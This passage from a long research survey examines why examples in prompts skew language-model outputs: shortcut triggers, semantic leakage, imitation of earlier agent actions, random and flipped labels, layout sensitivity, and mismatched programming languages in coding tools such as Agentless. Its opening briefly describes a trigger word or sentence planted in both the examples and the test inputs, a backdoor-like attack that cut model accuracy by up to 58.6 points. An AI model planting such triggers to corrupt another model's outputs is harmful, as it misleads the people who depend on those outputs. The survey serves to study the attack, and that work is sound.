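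The trigger lowered the models' accuracy. OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, got 96.0% of one set of film reviews right with ordinary prompts. The trigger word reduced this by 20.6 points and the trigger sentence by 33.7. Accuracy changed little when the trigger was only in the examples or only in the test inputs, so the drop depended on its being in both. Less artificial triggers, such as writing the examples in biblical or Shakespearean English, also worked. In a prompt with eight examples, a single trigger was enough.

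Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Their figures support this overall, but not in every test. On product reviews, the trigger sentence lowered the 2.7-billion-weight model's score by 58.6 points and the 13-billion-weight model's by 34.6. All of these models date from before 2023.

When a prompt contains only one example, every feature of the example's input appears alongside its answer, and nothing else in the prompt shows which features matter. A model's use of shortcuts isn't evidence for copying over inference, however. If a word appears only in examples with one label, it is evidence for that label, and a Bayesian learner with no prior knowledge of film reviews would use it too.

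### Meaning that leaks from the prompt

A word in the prompt can also influence the output through its associations, without the model reusing it directly. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage. In one example, GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". An induction head that repeats tokens can't explain this, because neither "school" nor "bus" is in the prompt.

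To measure the effect, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts containing a concept such as "yellow" or "koalas", each paired with a control prompt that left the concept out. They counted how often the output from the first prompt was closer in meaning to the concept than the control output was. Without leakage, this would happen 50% of the time. All 13 models scored well above that. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%, depending on the method of measuring similarity. Llama models mostly leaked more with instruction training than without it.

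Some of this could be reasonable inference. People seldom mention a man's favourite colour just before his job unless the two are related, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up that habit. Other cases are harder to explain this way. In one prompt, a woman got cold feet when it was her turn to speak, and stayed at home the next day because she had hurt her "…". GPT-4o completed the sentence with "ankle". Getting cold feet means losing one's nerve, so the literal meaning of "feet" affected the answer even though it was irrelevant.

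Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, ran a stricter test. They gave a model a secret word and asked for a short story, telling it not to mention the word or hint at it, so the model had no reason to think the word was wanted. A second copy of the model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret word, which it would get right half the time by guessing.

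The secret word never appeared in any story, but it often influenced the setting and imagery. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. For five of the seven models, the reader picked the right story between 64% and 79% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reader was right 42% and 45% of the time, slightly but significantly below chance. Holtzman and West interpret this as leakage in reverse, where a model reveals the secret by writing a story unlike it. When they told the models to avoid anything associated with the secret, the reader scored far below chance for most models because the stories were now conspicuously unlike the secret. For example, when Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety.

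The idea that the model infers what the user wants does not predict this, since the user has said plainly that the word should have no effect. But instructions sometimes work, as the "negative examples" label did in Liu and colleagues' experiments with bad advice. The type of output also matters. Short jokes leaked nothing, mostly because the models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was, and only Llama 4 clearly leaked in five-paragraph essays. A bug report with four fixed fields leaves less room for stray associations than a story does, although the description of the bug is still free text.

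### Repeated answers and repeated actions

In recent tests, models still sometimes repeat an example's answer outright. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can analyse measurements from physics experiments. A typical prompt contains three tables of measurements, states one property of each (2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electron-volts, for instance), and asks for the same property of a fourth table. In preliminary tests, the models sometimes gave an example's answer instead of working out the new one, though Wong and colleagues don't report how often. They then chose test questions whose answers differed from those of the examples, because a copied answer could otherwise have been marked correct, which is a risk for any benchmark that puts examples in its prompts.

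Examples can also come from the model's own actions. An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as opening a web page or running a command. After each step, the software adds the action and its result to the context, so the agent's history comes to resemble a long series of examples. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes the effect at Manus, a company that makes such an agent. While reviewing a batch of 20 resumes, the agent often repeated similar actions because its context was full of them. This led to drift, overgeneralisation and sometimes made-up content.

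Manus addressed the problem by making the history less uniform. Its software slightly varies the templates, phrasing, order and formatting it uses to record actions and results. The company was describing its own product and published no measurements, so we can't tell how often the problem occurred or how much the variation helped. Some repetition would also be correct, since reviewing twenty resumes calls for fairly similar steps.

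Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They found that when an agent writes a token, it gives unusually high attention to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies, as one would expect if the model were using those replies as templates. They then tried deleting most of the history at regular intervals. In their main setting, the software kept only the latest round whenever the history reached 12 rounds. Across eight environments, including mazes and online shopping, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9. GPT-4o-mini gained less, from 64.6 to 71.1, and did better with the full history in two of the eight environments.

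Shorter contexts can also help because models tend to do worse on long inputs in general, but Wan and colleagues argue that much of the benefit comes from reducing imitation. As the history grew, the model paid more attention to its own replies and about the same amount to the user's messages. They also trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it chose with a short history over those it chose with a long one. This reduced the template-like attention by about 11% and raised the score with regular deletion to 72.5. The attention patterns are still only correlated with the failures, but deleting history improves performance however one interprets those patterns.

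Ji points out a drawback to deleting history. Manus deliberately leaves failed actions in the context because a model that sees an error is less likely to make it again. If that is right, whether a model repeats an action depends partly on what followed it, not just on the action having appeared in the context.

### Right answers that no example contains

The main objection to copying is that it can't explain correct answers to inputs unlike any example. GPT-3's answer of "Polish" for Marie Curie, for instance, was in none of its examples. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and following the rule lead to different answers. One of their prompts defines endings for made-up words:

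```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug = ?
```

The rule gives `wug-or-nak`, but copying the endings of the closest example, `zud-or-um`, gives `wug-or-um`. Because the words and endings change with every prompt, a model can't have memorised the answer.

Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia-12B, an older open model, copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. To find which part of the prompt controlled this choice, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to single parts of it. Blocking the `-um` in the closest example made the bigger difference in models that copied, while blocking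 the word "many" in the question made the bigger difference in models that applied the rule.

Even a model that answers correctly here is copying in a sense, because `-or` and `-nak` both come from the prompt. A correct report on `collect.py` likewise copies the file name and `add_name` from the user's script. Copying from the wrong place causes the errors, and an induction head's rule of repeating whatever came next last time doesn't explain how a model finds the right place.

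Preventing the copying does not produce the right answer either. In one small model, Yang and colleagues took ten heads that favoured the copied answer and trained them to stop attending to the misleading ending. The heads' attention to it fell almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the correct form. When the researchers instead continued training a 1.7-billion-weight model and replaced 3% of the text with documents that define endings and then use them, the model learned to write the correct form nearly every time. By the same reasoning, stopping the bug-finding tool from copying its Java report would improve its diagnosis of `collect.py` only if the model could already recognise a shared default list.

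## Third explanation: examples set the form more than they teach the task

Under the third explanation, one Java bug report won't teach a model to recognise a shared default list, which it must learn in training. The bug report mostly supplies form. It gives the model a layout with four fields and leads it to expect files like `OrderService.java`.

If this explanation is right, the example should work about as well with a wrong diagnosis, as long as it looks like a normal one. The developer could wrongly blame the fault in `OrderService.java` on a missing object, and the tool's reports on other files should be about as good.

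### Examples with random answers

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested this prediction on six models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Of its 26 datasets, 16 were classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech, and 10 were sets of multiple-choice questions. (The two largest models took only six of the 26.) Each prompt normally had 16 examples. The researchers chose answers in two ways, so they counted 12 models in all. The direct method picks the answer $y$ that is most probable given the input $x$. The channel method picks the answer that makes the input most probable:

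$$\text{direct: } \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{channel: } \arg\max_y\, p(x \mid y)$$

The main test kept the examples' inputs but replaced each answer with a random one from the allowed set. A news item about rising revenue might then carry the label "neutral" instead of "positive". Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even examples with only wrong answers gave better scores than no examples. With these all-wrong examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions, but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

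The researchers concluded that the models had already learned in pretraining which inputs go with which answers. Consistent with this, four examples clearly beat none, but using more than eight hardly raised scores. A few examples may be enough to show the form, whereas learning a new link between inputs and answers should take many.

They then changed other parts of the examples. Except in the last row, the table gives each result relative to examples with random but allowed answers.

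| Change to the examples | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs come from unrelated text | Allowed answers, layout | 3 to 16 points lower in most settings |
| Answers are random English words | Inputs, layout | 5 to 16 points lower (direct), 0 to 2 lower (channel) |
| Only inputs, or only answers | Neither the pairing nor the layout | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

So the right kind of input, the right set of answers and the pairing of the two all mattered more than whether the answers were correct. However, none of the tasks required free-text answers, and a bug report is mostly free text. The researchers expected the same result for free text but did not test it.

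### Examples with unrelated inputs

For the first row of the table, the researchers took sentences of similar length from a large collection of web news. A prompt might then give a description of a colour-printed lithograph, labelled "neutral", as an example before an ordinary item of financial news. GPT-J lost accuracy with both methods, and its accuracy with the direct method on multiple-choice questions was significantly lower than with no examples.

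The exception was MetaICL, a GPT-2 model given extra training on tasks with examples. With the direct method, it kept 95% of its gain from examples in classification and 82% in multiple choice, even when the examples had unrelated inputs and random answers. The researchers think the extra training taught it to rely on the simplest features of examples, such as their layout, and ignore the rest.

The test with unrelated inputs is the most informative of these about mismatched inputs. Random answers leave the examples' inputs similar to the one the model must answer, while a mismatch removes that similarity. When the bug-finding tool gets a Python script, its example has a correct answer and a usable layout, but its input is in the wrong language. GPT-J's result shows that examples like this can be worse than none. The researchers suggest that familiar inputs help because they make the task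 more like ordinary text prediction, in which a passage usually continues in a similar way.

The size of the loss is probably a poor guide to the Java case, though, because a description of a lithograph isn't financial news, while a Java file is a valid input for a bug finder. The answers in this test were also random.

A milder mismatch did less harm to larger models. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, an early instruction-trained family, with examples from one collection of film reviews and test reviews from another. They also renamed the labels "foo" and "bar", so only the examples showed what each label meant. On the same test reviews, the smallest model scored 80% with examples from the matching collection and 44% with examples from the other one. The next model fell from 91% to 61%.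 The two largest barely changed, from 94% to 90% and from 93% to 92%. Ordinary labels might have reduced the losses, because a model can also use the meaning of a word like "positive".

### Replies about correct answers

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) disputed the finding about random answers. Its authors varied the percentage of correct labels in the examples and fitted a straight line to the results on 17 classification datasets:

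$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here $y$ is the accuracy, $s$ is the percentage of examples with correct labels, and the slope $\beta_1$ measures how much accuracy changes as $s$ increases. The slope was about 0.31, so going from all wrong to all correct labels added roughly 31 points of accuracy. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points.

The two papers' results differ this much partly because they measured different things. The 31-point figure comes from the direct method, and the channel method is less sensitive to wrong labels. Averages also hide differences between datasets. On the datasets where correct labels hardly mattered, the models often did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so wrong ones couldn't lower their accuracy much.

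Flipping labels can also change how often each one appears. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, flipping the labels marks most of the examples as hateful, and a model with majority label bias will then predict "hateful" more often. To test for this, the researchers balanced the labels in several unbalanced datasets. The average slope was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights, and 0.31 for GPT-J, so the bias explains only part of the effect.

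Two other results matter for a prompt like the bug-finding tool's. Correct labels mattered less when the prompt had fewer examples (the tests used between 1 and 16) and when it described the task in more detail. The paper also acknowledges that other parts of the examples, such as the kind of input, have a stronger effect than correct labels do.

Lu and colleagues found that the effect of wrong labels depends on the model. They replaced every label in the examples with its opposite, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The accuracy of the largest InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy changed little and mostly stayed at or above 50%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon, two families of open models, also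 usually did significantly worse with flipped labels.

Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31% accuracy with flipped labels, but the instruction-trained versions, called Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction training makes a model rely more on the usual meanings of words. It doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 followed them despite having had instruction training.

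All of these label tests used models from before 2024. For current models, Liu and colleagues' experiments with bad advice are some evidence that the content of answers matters, because the effect they found in some models should not occur if examples supply only form. However, research from 2025 found that worked examples mainly align the format of the output.

The strong version of the third explanation, in which correct answers hardly matter, therefore fails for at least some larger models. The explanation holds up better in a weaker version, in which form matters a great deal and a single example is more likely to convey form than teach a new skill.

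### Layout

If examples mainly supply form, small details of their layout might have large effects. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured this on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five examples in the prompt. They varied only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options, and kept the examples and their order fixed. For each task they tried ten layouts that a person might plausibly write, and computed the spread:

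$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{accuracy}(p_i) - \min_i \text{accuracy}(p_i)$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ are the layouts. The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points for every LLaMA-2 model they tested, and the largest was 76 points, for the version with 13 billion weights. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not remove the problem. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 layouts.

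Sclar and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B sort passages into four types of stereotype. With one example in the prompt, the model got 4.3% right when the field names were `passage:` and `answer:`, and 82.6% without the colons. Those scores come from comparing the probabilities of the allowed answers. When the researchers instead scored the text the model wrote, the version with colons did better, 61.2% to 33.2%.

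Both results would have been hard to predict. A layout that works well for one model doesn't reliably suit another. When one layout beat another on one model, it did the same on a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Improving a layout step by step doesn't work well either. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as it would if the three layouts' accuracies were in random order.

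These figures measure prompt sensitivity rather than skew, because the examples and the new input always shared a layout. To measure skew, an experimenter would have to change only the examples' layout and see whether the answers moved towards the new layout.

### Newer measurements of wording and layout

Later models are still sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) asked seven models questions as simple as whether "North" belongs to a set of the four compass directions. Each model was right most of the time, but only a few wordings produced correct answers to every question from all seven, and one class of wordings had none that did. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the best template for a dataset was the same across models only about 30% of the time, and the worst template about 43% of the time. With an average of about six templates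 per dataset, two models choosing at random would agree roughly one time in six. So a template that works well on one model is only a weak guide to what will work on its replacement.

*From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tested 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions, running each three times. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, while chance variation in a three-run average was only about 3 points. Some of this difference is to be expected, because some prompts asked for particular reasoning steps and so differed in more than layout. But the shortest prompts did about as well as several of the elaborate ones.

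*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. A change of template changes the model's internal state $h$ by some amount $\Delta h$. To a first approximation, this limits the change in the log probability of the next token $y$:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \; \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The first factor on the right is how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the original state $h_0$, and the second is how far the new template has moved the state. From layer to layer, the first factor shrinks but the second grows, so the limit never gets close to zero. A high limit doesn't prove that the answer will change, but it means the later layers can't be relied on to cancel a difference in wording.

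*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested four models on 230 Java and 230 Python problems under five system prompts. The first prompt contained only a request for a working method, and each later one added a rule. Without examples, the choice of prompt rarely made a statistically significant difference. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, solved 37.4% of the Java problems with the first prompt and 42.6% with the best one.

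Whether a model solves a particular problem can still depend entirely on the prompt. Looking for the Java problem most sensitive to the prompt, Cheng and Mastropaolo chose one about reading a stream of data into a buffer. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved it with only one of the five prompts, the one whose last rule was to think step by step in private. Apart from one line, the successful program was identical to one that failed. That line, `this.position = 0;`, set a variable that the official solution doesn't have.

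The successful program was not especially good either, because it assumed that the stream correctly reports how much data remains. The tests apparently never checked that assumption. The problem is a deliberately extreme case, so it shows how small a difference can separate success from failure, but not how often this happens.

### Length, tone and formatting

None of these experiments measured how much an example's length, tone or formatting carries over into the answer. Sclar and colleagues pointed out that their method would work for text length or formality as well as accuracy, but left differences in style to later research.

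Their tests did show one kind of carry-over. On tasks that called for a sentence, such as continuing a story, models often gave the answer and then started writing another example, extending the series in the prompt. The researchers had to discard everything after the first line break.

Some evidence suggests that a model's style can change without much effect on the substance of its answers. *From Canonical to Complex* notes that giving a model a persona or an emotional framing can change its tone and wordiness but rarely its reasoning. That observation is about instructions, though, and an example written in a chatty tone may work differently.

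One example per label can also fail to set the form. In the tests with "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets with one example per label, but not with two or more. Guessing between the two labels would have given about 50%, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the model was not using the new labels. An unusual format may therefore need several examples, while a model probably picks up a familiar one, such as a short bug report, more easily.

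Measuring the effect of length would be simple. The developer of the bug-finding tool could write several versions of the Java report with the same diagnosis, from one line to thirty, and run each version on the same hundred scripts. If $L_e$ is the length of the example's report and $L_a$ the average length of the tool's reports, the results would give the slope $b$ in

$$\log L_a = a + b \log L_e$$

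A slope of 0 would mean that the example's length does not affect the length of the reports, while a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the example's length doubles theirs. Counting the correct diagnoses in the same runs would show whether a change in length also affects accuracy.

### When a change of form lowers accuracy

Even if examples mainly set the form of an answer, they can still affect its accuracy. In tests by Sclar and colleagues, some layouts stopped models from giving any allowed answer, right or wrong. Across tasks and layouts, the share of allowed answers correlated with accuracy at 0.64 to 0.76 for two LLaMA-2 models and at 0.93 to 0.96 for two Falcon models. Some correlation is inevitable, since an answer outside the allowed set can't be correct. But the correlation for Falcon is so high that most of the variation in accuracy seems to come from whether the model gave an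 allowed answer at all.

In programming, the wrong form can stop correct logic from running. Cheng and Mastropaolo also tested prompts with the same three examples for every problem. Under the shortest system prompt, these examples cut Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's success rate on Java from 37.4% to 7.0%, but on Python only from 23.9% to 23.0%.

The second system prompt adds only a rule about form, which is to follow the function signature, parameters and output type given in the problem. Without examples, this rule made no difference to the model's score on Java. With the three examples, it raised the score from 7.0% to 17.0%, reversing about a third of the drop the examples had caused. Adding a rule about handling invalid inputs raised it to 29.6%.

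So at least part of the loss probably came from the form of the programs. Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that the examples introduced conventions that competed with those the model had learned in training. They did not sort the failures by cause, so the rest of the loss could also have come from form, or from worse solutions.

The order of the fields in a report creates another risk. The bug-finding tool's model writes `class` and `method` before `bug`. If it invents a class for `collect.py`, it then predicts the diagnosis from text that includes that class, which makes it more likely to report a bug that would make sense in a class.

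## When the example is in one language and the input in another

Mismatched programming languages are a good test of the three explanations, because software can identify a program's language and an experimenter can translate an example without changing its task.

### What each explanation predicts

The following predictions come from the explanations, not from any published experiment. They are about the bug-finding tool, where the prompt's one example is a Java report and the input is a user's Python script.

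If the model infers what the user wants, more information should remove most of the skew. The developer could add a sentence saying that the tool accepts files in any language, or a second example in Python whose report leaves out the class field. Either would show that the tool isn't only for Java.

If the model copies, the added sentence should have little effect, and a second example would give the model more names to copy. Zhao and colleagues found a recency bias in GPT-3, so the tool might start naming the Python example's file instead of `OrderService.java`.

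If examples mostly set the form, the tool should make mistakes such as inventing a class or writing `add_name` in Java syntax, but still find the shared default list about as often as it does without an example.

These predictions partly overlap. An instruction that mentions Python also puts the word "Python" in the prompt, which could make Python output more likely without any inference about the user. A sentence that names no language, such as "the language of the example is arbitrary", would be a cleaner test. Copying can also produce the wrong form with the right diagnosis, since a model can copy a layout as easily as a name. The third explanation differs mainly in its prediction that accuracy should not fall.

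### A Flask example in a JavaScript project

Something close to the invented case has happened with a real coding tool. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that repairs bugs in a fixed series of steps, without letting the model plan its own. The model first sees a tree of the project's folders and files, and lists the files that probably need changes. It then sees an outline of only the classes and functions in those files, and picks out the relevant ones. After narrowing the search further, sometimes to single lines, it writes several candidate fixes, and the system uses tests to choose among them.

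Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark made from real bug reports on GitHub. This was the best result of any open-source system at the time.

Its prompts contained Python examples. The bug-finding prompts used file names such as `file1.py`, and the bug-fixing prompt showed an edit to `mathweb/flask/app.py`, a file in a made-up web application. Every project in SWE-bench is in Python, so the examples always matched the language of the input, and the benchmark could not have revealed problems caused by a mismatch.

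The mismatch arose when other researchers wanted to use Agentless on other languages. For *SWE-bench Multimodal*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) collected 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, most with images in the bug report. Agentless solved none of the development tasks until they adapted it. Their changes included replacing all the Python snippets in its prompts with JavaScript equivalents.

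Agentless scored 0% because of its Python-specific code, not because of the Python snippets. It outlined files with a module that can read only Python, so it could not outline a JavaScript file. Replacing this module with a general parsing library still gave 0%, because other parts of the system needed outlines structured like Python's. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues then spent 15 hours writing a JavaScript parser from scratch. They also replaced the indented file tree with full file paths, which they found extremely important for stopping models from inventing paths.

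With all of these changes, Agentless solved 3.1% of the test tasks using GPT-4o and 6.2% using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper gives no result for changing the snippets alone. It also gives no separate result for changing the example in a simpler system, which retrieves relevant files and asks the model for a fix. The researchers replaced that system's Python example with a JavaScript one, but they also added bug-reproduction code to the prompt at the same time.

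One of the remaining failures was caused by an incomplete outline of the code, although the patch alone could easily be mistaken for skew from a Python example in the prompt. The bug was in a component called `Tab`, which the project defined as an arrow function, a compact JavaScript form. The outline left `Tab` out because the software did not recognise arrow functions. The adapted Agentless wrote a whole new `Tab` in a step-by-step style more typical of Python, whereas the official fix made a small change to the existing one. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the raw code, it correctly identified `Tab` as the faulty component.

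*ContextBench* (2026) later adapted the prompts to each project automatically. This benchmark has 1,136 tasks in eight programming languages, and 624 of them are in a language other than Python. The adapted version of Agentless counts the file extensions in a project, takes the most common one and puts it into the examples. It also replaces the Flask edit with a "Hello World" edit in the project's main language. For a Java project, the changes look like this:

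| Part of the example | Original prompt | Adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| File names when searching for the bug | `file1.py`, `file2.py` | `file1.java`, `file2.java` |
| Class and method in the sample answer | `MyClass1`, `MyClass2.my_method` | The same |
| File to edit | `mathweb/flask/app.py` | `example/Hello.java` |
| Code to find | `from flask import Flask` | `System.out.println("Hello World");` |
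| Replacement | The same line with `import math` above it | One line that prints "Hello" and one that prints "World" |

According to the paper, the first change eliminates language-specific bias when the model looks for the bug, and the second helps models understand the syntax. The paper gives no figures for either effect. Its main comparison includes Agentless only with the new prompts. Using GPT-5, Agentless solved 45.2% of 500 tasks at the first attempt. The other four systems solved between 47.2% and 51.2%, but they differ from Agentless in far more than their examples.

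The adapted examples can still mismatch the input. Their sample answer always contains classes, but Go, Rust and C, which account for 235 of the benchmark's tasks, have none. This is much the same problem as the `class` field in the invented Java report. Choosing one extension per project also works badly for projects that mix languages. In *SWE-bench Multimodal*, 28% of the official fixes changed more than one type of file, for example TypeScript and CSS.

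The new prompts change the example's subject in both Python and Java projects, but they change its language only in Java projects, because the new Python example, a "Hello World" edit, is still in Python. Running the old and new prompts on both kinds of project would give a rough estimate of how much the language matters beyond the subject, though the projects differ in other ways too.

### File names that belong to no project

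The Flask example comes from Aider, an older open-source coding tool. Xia and colleagues credit Aider with the compact edit format that Agentless uses, and the example seems to have come with the format. The page *Aider*, a third-party copy of the tool's prompts, includes two worked examples that edit `mathweb/flask/app.py`. One replaces a hand-written factorial function with Python's built-in one, and the other replaces a hand-written prime number test with one from a mathematics library.

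These examples teach the model a format. Aider's software has to find the right place in a file and apply the change automatically, so the model has to mark old and new lines precisely. The file name, the language and the arithmetic in the examples are incidental. Aider's prompts also contain instructions to follow the project's existing conventions and to use the file path exactly as the user gave it, which should limit copying.

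If models copied the example outright, some would try to edit `mathweb/flask/app.py` in projects that have no such file. There seem to be no published reports of this, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. An edit to a missing file usually fails when Aider tries to apply it. Aider then adds the error to the conversation and the model can try again, so the user may never have reason to report it.

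There is better evidence that models copy part of a path. ATheorell, a developer of another open-source coding tool, removed the placeholder `some/dir/` from its prompt in January 2024 because it led the model to add that folder to real file names. According to OpenOxide's *Edit Formats*, a third-party guide to how such tools work, Aider checks for a similar error, in which the model puts a false directory from the prompt's example in front of a file name. The directory is presumably `path/to`, since the prompt for that format contains `path/to/filename.js`.

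In these errors, the model combined a folder from the example with a file name from the user's project. That looks like copying from two places, and a sensible reading of the request would not lead to it. But the model might also have taken `some/dir/` for a required part of the format, since a placeholder is meant to show where something goes, and then the third explanation would fit better. Replacing the placeholder with a realistic folder such as `billing/` could distinguish the two explanations. The model should add `billing/` about as often as it added `some/dir/` if it was copying, and less often if it mistook the placeholder for part of the format.

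False paths don't always come from an example, either. The models that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested produced fewer false paths when the prompt listed full paths instead of an indented tree, which suggests that the models had trouble parsing the tree.

An example can also affect which files an agent opens. The blog post *I Put One Example in a Prompt* describes a developer's test in which an agent explored a project through a web server. Over ten runs, the server logged 70 requests, 39 for directory listings and 31 for TypeScript files. The agent never opened a Markdown file, even though the project had a README and an `AGENTS.md` file written for agents. The developer traced this to one sentence in the prompt that contained an example.

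This narrowing of the task is hard to notice because an agent's answer may not show which files it ignored. The log alone can't prove that the example was responsible, because an agent that makes about seven requests per run might skip the documentation anyway. Only runs without the example would show whether it does.

Newer models may not need such examples to learn the format. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards have a patch tool that, according to OpenOxide, they learned to use in training. A developer can switch it on without describing the format or including the Flask example in the prompt.

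### Drift towards Python without an example

A model that writes Python after a Python example might have written Python anyway. *Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2025) studied how often this happens, using ten models and about 75,000 programs in 16 languages. The researchers asked the models to write new programs and translate existing ones, then used software to identify the language of each program. The software was 98.2% accurate on a sample they checked.

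In one of their illustrations, the prompt asks for a Java function and supplies its beginning, including a Java class and a method that returns an `Integer`. CodeLlama-13B, an open model for programming, answered with a Python function and three Python tests. The prompt contained no Python example, but if it had, the example would have seemed the obvious cause of the switch to Python.

To find the models' default language, the researchers gave them 880 programming problems from LiveCodeBench without naming a language. Four of the ten models wrote Python every time. Three more wrote Python for all but one problem each. The detection software labelled those three programs as Scala that did not parse, so the labels may be wrong. The main exception was Mistral-7B, which used Python for only 66.7% of the problems and C++ for 93% of the rest. The problems come from programming contests, where C++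 is common, so the subject of the input may have affected the choice.

Twist and colleagues found a similar preference for Python when they asked models to start projects for which Python was a poor fit. Models sometimes drift to other languages, though. Moumoula and colleagues also found that models often confuse languages with similar syntax, such as C# and Java. Models tended to switch to languages in which they could write valid code, so a program in the wrong language often passes a syntax check for that language.

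An experiment on skew therefore needs a run without an example as its baseline. For a Python example and a task in Ruby, the skew towards Python is

$$\text{skew} = p(\text{Python output} \mid \text{Python example}) - p(\text{Python output} \mid \text{no example})$$

Suppose a model wrongly answers in Python 25% of the time with the example and 20% without it. The skew is then 5 percentage points, although someone who saw only the first figure might attribute all 25 points to the example.

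Python is also a poor choice for the example in such an experiment. A Python example could not have increased the use of Python by the four models that always wrote it for LiveCodeBench. An example in PHP or Rust leaves much more room for an effect. Kumar and colleagues saw a nearly complete switch with these languages, though they changed more than the function.

The most effective remedy in Moumoula and colleagues' tests was an explicit keyword for the language, while instructions in ordinary prose had limited influence. This is some evidence against the first explanation, because "Write this in Java" and a tag saying `java` mean the same thing, so a model that inferred the user's wishes should respond to both. A model that depends on surface patterns could respond more to the tag, because code in its training data often follows one. But most of the models tested were small, with 7 to 16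 billion weights, and leading models may follow plain instructions much better.

### When examples help

An example in the right language can reduce the drift. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022), Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that models asked for Ruby made fewer errors from writing Python when the prompt included three Ruby examples. All three explanations predict this, because the examples are evidence that the user wants Ruby, provide Ruby code to copy, and show what a Ruby answer looks like. Removing such examples to avoid skew could bring back more of the Python errors.

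Examples in a different language from the input can also help. Research from July 2025 found that Python examples improved models' judgements of Java code. This is nearly the reverse of the invented case, where a Java example precedes a Python script.

The type of answer probably matters a great deal here. A judgement about code can be a single word or a score, which wouldn't contain any Python syntax. If the examples showed what to look for, the model could apply that to Java and would have little to ignore. A model that writes a Java program after a Python example has to use the example's method without copying its syntax. The bug-finding tool falls between these two cases, because its report names parts of the user's code but contains no program.

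The result fits the third explanation fairly well, because the examples could have clarified the task and the form of the judgement while the model's knowledge of Java came from training. But the test covered only short judgements, so we can't tell from it whether the examples would have made the form of a longer answer worse.

### Human languages

The same questions arise when the example is in English and the user writes in, say, Korean. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. Some of its prompts are in the language the answer should be in, while others are in English and ask for an answer in a different language.

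Llama and Mistral chat models often failed these tests, and even the strongest models sometimes replied in the wrong language. Models whose instruction training was mostly in English were particularly prone to this. Complicated prompts and more random sampling made the problem worse, while adding a few examples reduced it somewhat.

As with Python, models drift towards widely used languages even without an example, and suitable examples can counter this. *Language Confusion Gate* partly explains the drift. Models tend to represent the tokens of widely used languages with larger numbers in their output layer, which makes them more likely to choose those tokens.

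Mismatched examples in human languages also seem to do little harm when the answer is a label. In *Language Models are Few-shot Multilingual Learners* (2021), Winata, Madotto and colleagues gave models a few examples in English and then asked them to classify text in other languages. The models did significantly better than chance and were competitive with existing systems built for the task. These were early models, and a model that picks from a fixed list of labels can't answer in the wrong language. The experiment shows that what a model learns from English examples can carry over to other languages, but it didn't measure how often a longer reply would slip into English.

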